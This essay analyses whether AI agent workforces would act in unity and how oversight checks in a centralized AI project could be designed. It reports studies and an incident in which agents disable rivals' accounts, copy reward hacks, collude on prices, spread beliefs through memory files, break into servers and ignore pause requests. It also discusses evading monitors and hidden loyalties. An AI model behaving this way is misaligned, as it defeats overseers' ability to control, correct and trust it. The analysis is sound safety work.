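People disagree about what the law requires, which makes it harder to obey. Two federal courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, and an AI procurement officer would have had to guess which conclusion would prevail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considered letting a committee interpret the rules for AI systems, but saw that the committee could use that power to stage a coup. They also accept that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards. Contracts may be harder to remove, because a government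 cannot change a supplier's terms on its own.

The US government has so far tried to reduce suppliers' control over the AI it buys. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude would, on its face, still allow a model to refuse unlawful ones. But President Trump's June 2026 memorandum is meant to stop suppliers from changing an agency's AI without approval. A supplier that wanted its AI to refuse a president's unlawful orders would therefore probably have to build that in before delivery, with the buying agency's agreement.

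## Whether an AI workforce would act as one

A leader who replaced every employee with AI agents would still need those agents to work toward the same goals. There is a good case that they would do this better than people. Shulman (2010) made an early version of this case for software copies of human brains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. An organisation could thoroughly test the loyalties of one copy, save it and run it billions of times. It would replace each running copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before experience could change its values. Shulman thought such copies could staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force" and make a singleton easier to form. The same staff could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general in a seminar, *Evolutionary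 pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagined a Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive. The copies would replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the company's code, and a central AI would absorb whatever they learned. Patel expected almost no miscommunication and "no principal-agent problem" inside such a firm, but was only 25 per cent sure the picture was roughly right. Patel also expected a worse agency problem between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing. The human head of an AI project could be in the same position.

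Today's agents already have some of these advantages. They have no careers to protect, they can send each other long documents in seconds, and software can read everything they write. But the copies Shulman describes share values and loyalties, while copies of a current model share only their weights and the dispositions that come with them. Each agent also gets its own instructions, tools and record of earlier work, which can differ a great deal.

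### One model with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one model received incompatible orders. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, each copy soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work.

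Anthropic ran 120 of these four-hour episodes per model. Some ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or reached no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. In several of those, the agents held a contest over which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions to honour the result.

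Copying an AI does not guarantee that the copies will have settled aims. If a security chief and a head of safety quarrelled, the agents serving them might fight on their behalf. The agents might also resolve the quarrel among themselves, in which case one official's agents would have stopped following orders.

Copies might still cooperate because each expects the others to choose as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this with nine models in the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they told a model that it and the other player were 100 per cent similar, six of the nine always cooperated. GPT-5.4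 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100 per cent. Each of these rates comes from only ten runs.

Cooperation is also harder in larger groups, as a toy calculation with invented payoffs illustrates. Suppose an agent that cooperates gets 3 if everyone else cooperates and 0 if anyone does not, while an agent that defects gets 1. The agent thinks each of the others will join it in cooperating with probability 0.8. With one partner, it expects 3 × 0.8, or 2.4, from cooperating, which is better than the 1 it would get from defecting. With nine partners, it expects 3 × 0.8⁹, or about 0.4, so it defects. Kundu and colleagues likewise found that similarity was much less effective with more than two players.

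Exact copies would not have this problem, but Kundu and colleagues point out that agents are exact copies only if they share the same prompt and surrounding software as well as the same model. An organisation can't give all its agents the same prompt if it wants some of them to check the others' work.

### Cheap communication and missing facts

Agents that can easily share information may still not share it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts that only individual agents knew showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent. A leader who asked one of the weaker groups whether a new system was safe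 might get a confident majority verdict even though one agent knew a fact that refuted it.

Mythos 5's result suggests that better models may largely solve this. Joint work has improved less steadily. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game together, designating one agent as chief executive made little difference. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by rarely editing each other's files. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3 agents got stuck in a group guessing game because they kept reasoning about what the others would do, and that adding one line to the prompt helped.

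Copies also tend to make the same choices at the same time. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate code branches the same name. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Nobody had ordered any of this. A leader who sees thousands of agents doing the same thing might mistake a shared error for discipline.

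### Pay, supervision and punishment

Employers get people to carry out orders by rewarding, watching and punishing them. Kolt (2025) argued in *Governing AI Agents* that all three methods work poorly on AI agents.

Rewards make it in an employee's own interest to serve the employer. An AI agent has no use for a bonus unless someone designs it to want money for itself, which would give it a conflict of interest with its owner. Many of an AI agent's failures also come from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and a bonus does not help an agent that has misunderstood the task.

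Monitoring is difficult because agents work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. An owner who had people check every action would lose most of the benefit of automation. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they have the same weaknesses as the agents they check. Even when monitoring finds misconduct, someone still has to act on it.

Punishment deters people because they value their money, freedom and reputation. An owner can shut an agent down, but this is disruptive if important work depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. Designing agents to value their freedom would give them something to lose, but also a reason to resist.

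Kolt's argument complicates the case for unity, because AI agents have no careers and so a leader can't control them by threatening their careers. The problem grows when agents create subagents to help them. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human at the top, who usually knows much less about what it is doing.

However, developers can retrain an agent or rewrite its instructions, which employers cannot do with workers. Training has the same weakness as paying a lab for measurable milestones, since it strengthens whatever earns a high score, including undetected cheating. Monitoring looks more promising. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI ran its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning on records of the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*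 (2026), the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the tests during which the agents broke in, so the human decision about what to monitor still mattered more than the agents' transparency.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also learn from each other which rules they may ignore. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or tailoring code to them. Agents could submit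 correct code and fail, stop and report the fault, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats that passed were labelled "accepted". The following results come from several experiments, all with one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

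| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

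Rejecting a cheat discouraged other agents from cheating, but much less than a manager might expect. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. When the label was applied automatically, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they arrived before the system had accepted a cheat.

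Agents could also start cheating without an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours over several rounds. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no code carried a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. When they posted warnings, cheating was only 12 per cent by then. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Apart from the planted agents, Vaid did not choose which agents cheated, so this comparison alone is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments that varied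 what an agent saw.

The experiments show that what an organisation visibly accepts can matter more to its agents than its written rules. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label worked as a kind of permission, and some agents gave it as their reason for copying. A cheat also shows other agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which may be why so many copied even rejected cheats. If a leader ordered a careful safety review but the software approved hurried ones, the agents might soon all hurry, acting as one but against the leader's orders.

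There is much less evidence here of lasting factions. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The agents had no common goal beyond passing a test and no reason to protect one another, so the habit mostly disappeared when the example was removed.

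The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results don't settle which developer's models cheat less. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Nobody yet knows how often such cheats start in a real organisation, or whether other kinds of misconduct spread the same way.

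### Whether the agents' aims last

Shulman proposed replacing each copy before its values drifted. For current agents, this works only if the replacement does not pick up the old agent's ideas from its notes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one to spread a belief to the others. They counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file, which carries information from one session to the next.

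Some agents adopted the belief and passed it on. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the risk was real but currently limited. An organisation could reduce it further by controlling which notes each new copy reads, though the copies would then miss some useful experience.

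A leader may also change the workforce's dispositions by upgrading it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's models cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent. A company that switched from one Google model to another could therefore find its agents treating each other very differently, even with the same orders.

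Copying could make some promises easier to keep. Shulman suggested that rival states could admit joint teams of software inspectors to check a treaty. The states would regularly return the inspectors to a saved state so they could not carry away secrets. This would help a leader who wanted to prove it had paused, but both sides would have to trust the computers the inspectors ran on.

### Agents that organised themselves

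In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated against their operator's wishes, though no one had planned this as an experiment. They were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate, divided up the work and sometimes adopted one another's goals. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents formed a hierarchy and roughly 700 joined the attack.

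OpenAI wrote that the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Its agents disrupted each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part or objected to particular tactics. Behavior also depended heavily on the set-up. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

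Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concluded that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. Anderson recommended using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family, because copies of the same model may go wrong together. Anderson also expected uncontrolled groups to become more ambitious, because agents with goals too large to reach alone have the most reason to recruit help. The July incident is mixed evidence for this, since the agents kept to the narrow goal of passing their test.

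Separating agents may not prevent them from coordinating. In a pricing game, Anthropic told each of several agents to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even those without one matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

### Four ways an AI workforce could behave

These experiments and the July incident suggest four outcomes, which call for different responses from a leader.

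| Outcome | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Agents united behind the leader | They change course together when the leader orders it, even if this lowers their scores |
| Agents split among human factions | Their conflicts follow the instructions of rival officials, and swapping the instructions swaps the sides |
| Agents united around aims of their own | They work towards the same end whoever instructs them, and continue after their task is over |
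| Disorganised agents | Their clashes and duplicated work follow no common aim or sponsor, and clearer instructions or better tools reduce them |

Anthropic's three translators are a small example of agents split by human instructions. The Qwen3 agents in the guessing game were disorganised. Vaid's cheating agents don't fit any of the rows well, because they behaved alike but didn't work together towards a goal.

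In the July incident, some agents kept attacking after they had found the answer to their test because they wrongly believed that the grader required more. They were still pursuing a score that OpenAI had set up, even though the agents seemed united around aims of their own. The incident would be stronger evidence of independent aims if they had continued after learning that their score could no longer change.

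The two outcomes hardest to tell apart are agents united behind the leader and agents united around their own aims, because both could produce excellent work for years. As long as everyone in a project wants faster progress, the agents' speed doesn't show whose aims they serve. Their response to an order to pause would be more informative, because pausing goes against what most of them have learned to do. A leader could give this order without warning and check the data centre's electricity use to see whether the agents had paused, rather than rely on their own reports.

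Even that test has limits, because agents that recognised a drill might stop for it but keep going in a real emergency. OpenAI has found agents reasoning about how it would grade them. Agents with a secret loyalty built into them could also obey every practice order until the person they really served gave a different one.

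## Unity against internal checks

Suppose a leader solved all these problems, so that every employee and every AI agent stopped or started on command. The project would then be only as careful as its leader, because it would carry out a mistaken order to launch as reliably as a sensible order to pause. Internal checks reduce that danger by letting someone other than the leader delay, expose or block a decision, but they also make the project less unified. Whether they are worth that loss of unity depends on which mistakes they catch and whether they also make it harder to stop the project.

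### How many people should have to agree

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared ways of organising people who all make errors of judgement. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985) describes two extremes. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal goes ahead only if two reviewers approve it in turn. In a *polyarchy*, such as a market, a proposal that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees that vote.

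Suppose reviewers at an AI project judge proposals independently of one another, and each approves 80 per cent of safe proposals and 20 per cent of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe proposals passed | Dangerous proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 64% | 4% |
| Either of two reviewers can approve | 96% | 36% |
| Two out of three reviewers must approve | 90% | 10% |

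If both reviewers must approve, their chances of approval multiply (0.8 × 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.2). If either approval is enough, a proposal fails only when both reviewers reject it, so a dangerous one gets through with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The committee of three does better than one reviewer on both counts.

The best rule depends on how much harm a dangerous approval would do. If 90 of every 100 proposals are safe and each safe one is worth 1 unit, requiring two approvals is better than using a single reviewer once that harm exceeds 9 units, and better than using the committee once it exceeds 36. The harm from a catastrophe would be far more than 36 times the value of an ordinary experiment, so the project should require two approvals for the riskiest steps, even though it will then reject a third of its safe proposals.

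Separate labs can each take a dangerous step without the others' approval. If five labs independently consider the same step, and each has a 20 per cent chance of thinking it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 per cent. This can happen even if no lab is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016, and suggested that people in this position should share their evidence, or hold back when they expect most of the others to object.

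A merger would remove the unilateralist's curse, which is the added risk that arises when any one of several labs can act alone. A merged project with one decision-maker would take the dangerous step 20 per cent of the time, and one that required two approvals would take it only 4 per cent of the time. Most of the reduction in risk therefore comes from the merger, but the merged project is safest if authority within it is divided.

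### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The 4 per cent figure holds only if the reviewers err independently. If half the time they both rely on the same test report and so reach the same verdict, they will pass 12 per cent of dangerous proposals instead. Adding a third reviewer who relies on the same report in those cases lowers the figure only to about 10 per cent, and adding more such reviewers cannot lower it further than that.

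Reviewers also behave differently when they know someone else will check. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a reviewer in a hierarchy can sensibly be more lenient, because a later reviewer may catch the mistake. If that leniency raises each reviewer's pass rate to 90 per cent for safe proposals and 45 per cent for dangerous ones, requiring both approvals lets through 81 per cent of safe proposals and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. The project would then get the same results from two reviewers as from one strict reviewer.

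The political scientist Scott Sagan raised similar doubts about security guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three reasons:

- A *common-mode error* makes every part fail at once. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but it is also another engine that could catch fire. Likewise, each new guard might be working for the attackers.
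- *Social shirking* means that people make less effort because they expect someone else to act.
- *Overcompensation* means that people who feel protected take bigger risks.

NASA managers tolerated damage to the main rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters partly because each had a backup. On a cold morning in January 1986, both seals in one joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart. An AI project could make the same mistake by training a riskier model because it has a review board.

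In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, hiring more guards backfired because of common-mode errors, and shirking made the damage worse. Overcompensation alone did not make hiring more guards backfire, but it left the site more vulnerable to a common-mode error. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but not how strong the effects are at a real site.

Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on the strength of the effects Sagan described. In one of Sagan's calculations, each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force that is 75 per cent effective with one guard becomes useless with six. When Bunn instead reduced effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value for each extra guard, the collapse disappeared. One traitor among five guards is also much more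 dangerous than one among twenty. Bunn wanted to measure the effects in mock attacks. An AI project could similarly add proposals with known faults to its review queue and count how often two reviewers miss the same one.

### Stopping is also a decision

If two people must also approve a pause, the reviewers who pass only 64 per cent of safe launches may pass only 64 per cent of necessary pauses. George Tsebelis, a political scientist who built a general theory around this problem, argued in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) that more veto players make existing policy harder to change, whether it is good or bad. People should therefore welcome veto players only if they like the current policy.

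Suppose an AI project is training its next model, and three officials must all agree to any pause. Their ideal pauses are one, four and six months long, and each official prefers whatever is closest to their ideal. The first would rather have no pause than one longer than two months, so the three can agree only on a pause of less than two months. By majority vote, they would pause for four months.

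Now suppose the project has already scheduled a six-month pause, and the same three officials must all agree to shorten it. The official who wants six months refuses, so the project pauses for the full six. Nobody has changed their mind or gained power, because the vetoes only preserve whatever will happen unless all three agree.

Adding a fourth official who wants a three-month pause makes no difference in either case. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", because someone in between will accept anything that the officials on both sides accept. A safety board whose members think like the project's leaders is therefore a weak check, however many seats it has. But if the fourth official wants no pause, the project cannot stop once training has begun.

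A *veto on acting* lets someone block a new step, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to the internet. A *veto on stopping* lets someone keep the work going when others want to halt it. A leader that must be able to pause quickly can have many vetoes on acting but should have very few on stopping. It can be hard to tell from a rule's wording which kind it creates. For example, if two reviewers each independently miss a danger 20 per cent of the time, a dangerous training run continues 36 per cent of the time when both must object to stop it, but only 4 per cent of the time when both must approve for it to continue.

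The unilateralist's curse also applies to stopping. If each of 100 engineers can halt a training run, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so by mistake each month, the project will have a false alarm in about 63 per cent of months. That is tolerable if a false alarm stops work for an hour, but if every halt lasts for weeks, the project could lose its lead.

Removing vetoes can also make needed change possible. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Community, where each government could once block new laws. After the governments agreed in the late 1980s to decide many questions by qualified majority, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

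### Why a divided government can make better promises

Vetoes can also help the leader reassure its rivals. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied England before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings could borrow money and then change the terms. In 1672, for example, Charles II suspended repayments to the bankers who had lent to the Crown. After 1688 the monarch needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and many of the government's lenders had friends or seats in Parliament.

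The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest it paid fell over the following decades. Lenders trusted a weaker king more. According to PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, which gives the start of the article, the same rule works very differently depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it.

Some political scientists doubt that the veto made England keep its promises. They think England kept them only while a majority in Parliament wanted to. If they are right, a foreign government should ask who holds the veto as well as whether there is one.

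Aschenbrenner's plan depends on an American promise of noninterference, which a perfectly united leader could quickly break. The promise would be more credible if several independent people had to agree before the United States could use its AI against another country. Requiring their agreement only to make the promise would not help. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

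*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view that governments with more veto players are better at keeping to a policy and worse at adapting it. A leading AI project needs to be able to keep to its policies and to adapt them. It can ease the tension between these needs by letting one person order a pause while requiring several people to approve an attack or the end of an agreement.

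### Five designs for oversight

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises both discussed how to control a national AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a more detailed scheme. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes an oversight committee. The rules for handling nuclear weapons are a real-life comparison.

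| Design | Who can block a step | Who can halt the work | What protects the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's national project | Congress, through money and appointments; courts, if someone sues | The president, through the chain of command | The Constitution |
| The Harrises' chain of command | Anyone whose sign-off a major decision needs | Undecided | Building it in before the project needs it |
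| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Enough members to prevent a supermajority | Any technical employee, the president or the board | An act of Congress |
| The committee in *AI 2027* | A majority of the committee | A majority of the committee | A contract between the government and the lab |
| Nuclear two-person rule | Either person | Either person, by refusing to act | Locks, keys and codes |

Aschenbrenner relied on the government's existing checks, arguing in Situational Awareness that they have worked for centuries, while special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". OpenAI's board crisis supports his claim about the labs. But Congress can't check a project it doesn't know about, and he acknowledged that even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the AI project's key officials, which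 would let senators reject a director but wouldn't give them the power to block a training run.

He also hoped that allied countries would provide checks. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. In July 1945, Britain consented to the bombing of Japan. It gave up the veto in January 1948, when it wanted American help with its own atomic programme, which suggests that a weaker partner's veto may last only until the stronger partner has something to offer for it.

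In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harrises started from the nuclear chain of command. Specialists told them that commanders below the president have authority to launch in some circumstances, so that the response is not too slow. The Harrises wanted a similar division for AI, with a few people making narrow, urgent decisions and accountable officials making the rest. Major decisions would need several independent sign-offs, and no one would be allowed to question a highly persuasive AI alone. One executive suggested an ombudsman for AI control, and the Harrises wanted at least one full-time expert in such a role, with some authority over development and deployment.

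They also thought the project must be able to halt if it found a serious security breach, evidence that superintelligence would be too hard to control, or signs that oversight was about to fail. They left open how many people must sign off and who would order the halt. They asked how to remove a compromised leader without creating a procedure that someone could abuse. Those are the hardest parts of the design, so their proposal is better read as a list of requirements.

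Hastings-Woodhouse answers more of these questions by proposing a civilian board of technical experts. The board would vote before the project trained a large model, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever they wanted to give it more access. The technical team would have to present a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others.

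Stopping a training run would be much easier. Any technical employee could halt one through a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. The employee might then have an hour to explain the decision to the audit and risk teams, and the board would take over within several more hours if the threat looked credible. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Employees could use this power for sabotage, so the paper also considers letting them only request a pause. The choice between the two options depends on how fast an AI could escape control, which nobody knows.

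An act of Congress would protect the board better from the project's director than from the president. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members the president appoints with the Senate's approval. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson. A project's leaders could also avoid a board vote by keeping each training run just below the size that requires one. Tsebelis describes a similar manoeuvre in France. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign the government's decrees, the government put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

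In *AI 2027*, the government sets up its committee of officials and company executives after an employee leaks evidence that the leading lab's newest AI may be deceiving its makers. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese project is close behind. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes to keep using the AI, which eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes to slow down, and the lab builds AI that people can control, but a small group then holds enormous power. A single committee decides in one vote whether to proceed or stop, so the outcome depends on a few swing members. Since the scenario is fiction, it is evidence only of what its authors find plausible.

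The two-person rule for nuclear weapons makes it hard to act and easy to block action. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. If either officer does nothing, that crew cannot launch. Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear guard forces use a three-person rule.

The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons restricts the people who carry out a launch order, but the president can give that order alone. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Similarly, a two-person rule for copying an AI's weights would stop a rogue engineer from copying them alone, but it wouldn't stop a reckless director from ordering staff to copy them.

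Physical locks are harder to remove than policies, but someone still has to use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch, though the Air Force denied it.

### Checks that rest on policy

Hadshar and Davidson, in their Forethought note on whether to have a single Western project, doubted that checks inside one project would be as reliable as having rivals, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to abandon. They asked what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A director may lose nothing by ignoring a board, whereas a lab loses customers and staff if it ignores its competitors.

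A defender of the single project can reply that separate labs have no direct way to stop one another. A rival can expose a lab's faults, hire away its researchers or sell a safer product, but it can't vote on the lab's next training run. Its main way of limiting the lab's power is to keep up, which means racing. If any one of three labs can approve a dangerous step alone, the step goes ahead 49 per cent of the time.

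Each argument is right about a different danger. Having rival labs protects well against one group seizing power, because the others have AI of their own, but poorly against accidents, because any one lab can cause one. Requiring two approvals inside a single project protects well against accidents as long as people obey the rule, but it does little to stop a leader who no longer has to obey it.

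Hadshar and Davidson mentioned a mixed arrangement in which several projects would continue, but a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. Each project would need the central body's approval as well as its own, and none would control all the most powerful systems. The central body could still become too powerful or approve everything, but the projects would have their own experts and a commercial reason to object if it favoured a rival.

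They also questioned whether a merged project would use its longer lead for safety. If the government justifies the merger as a way to beat China, slowing down later may be harder politically, even if the project is further ahead. Every official who defended the project in those terms would have a reason to oppose a pause.

### A warning with a rival three months behind

Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training seems to behave better when it detects signs of a test. The evidence is ambiguous, and intelligence agencies think a Chinese project is three months behind.

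Under Aschenbrenner's design, training continues while the warning travels up the chain of command. The managers in that chain act as a hierarchy of reviewers who can screen out the warning. If it has to pass four managers, and each passes on 80 per cent of genuine warnings, the president hears of it 41 per cent of the time. If the president, like the reviewers above, would let a dangerous run continue 20 per cent of the time after hearing the warning, a dangerous run would continue 67 per cent of the time overall, mostly because nobody told the president.

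A direct channel would remove that problem and bring the figure down to 20 per cent. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the American system for urgent intelligence messages, which in its first year cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A president who heard the warning could order a pause the same day and end it a week later if the rival caught up faster than expected. Congress and the courts would probably learn of each decision only after it had taken effect.

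Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the engineer stops the run at once, and it stays stopped until the technical team persuades the board to restart it. For example, the board might have five members, each as accurate as the reviewers above, and require four votes to restart the run.

| Votes needed to restart | Safe run restarts | Dangerous run restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
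| Four of five | 74% | 1% |

Requiring four votes makes a mistaken restart much less likely, but it also holds back a quarter of safe runs. If the evidence is still ambiguous after three months, two doubtful members can keep the project stopped while the Chinese project takes the lead. The board is not supposed to consider the Chinese project's progress, because its job is to judge technical safety.

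Whether four votes are safer than three depends on how careful the rival is. In one hypothetical case, the American model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the rival builds its own system whenever the board refuses to restart. Requiring four votes instead of three lowers the chance of an American disaster by about half a percentage point, but raises the chance that the rival goes first by 19 points. If the rival's system has more than about a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the stricter rule makes the world less safe. The example uses invented numbers and treats the members' judgements as independent, but 3 per cent is low for a project that has been cutting corners to catch up.

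The president would probably reach a similar conclusion and press the board to restart, or try to replace the members who refused. A fixed rule could reduce that temptation. For example, the board might need four votes to restart in the first month and three after that. A stubborn minority could then delay the restart for more tests but could not use up the whole lead. With a rival two years behind, the project could require four votes throughout, because even a long and mistaken pause would leave it ahead.
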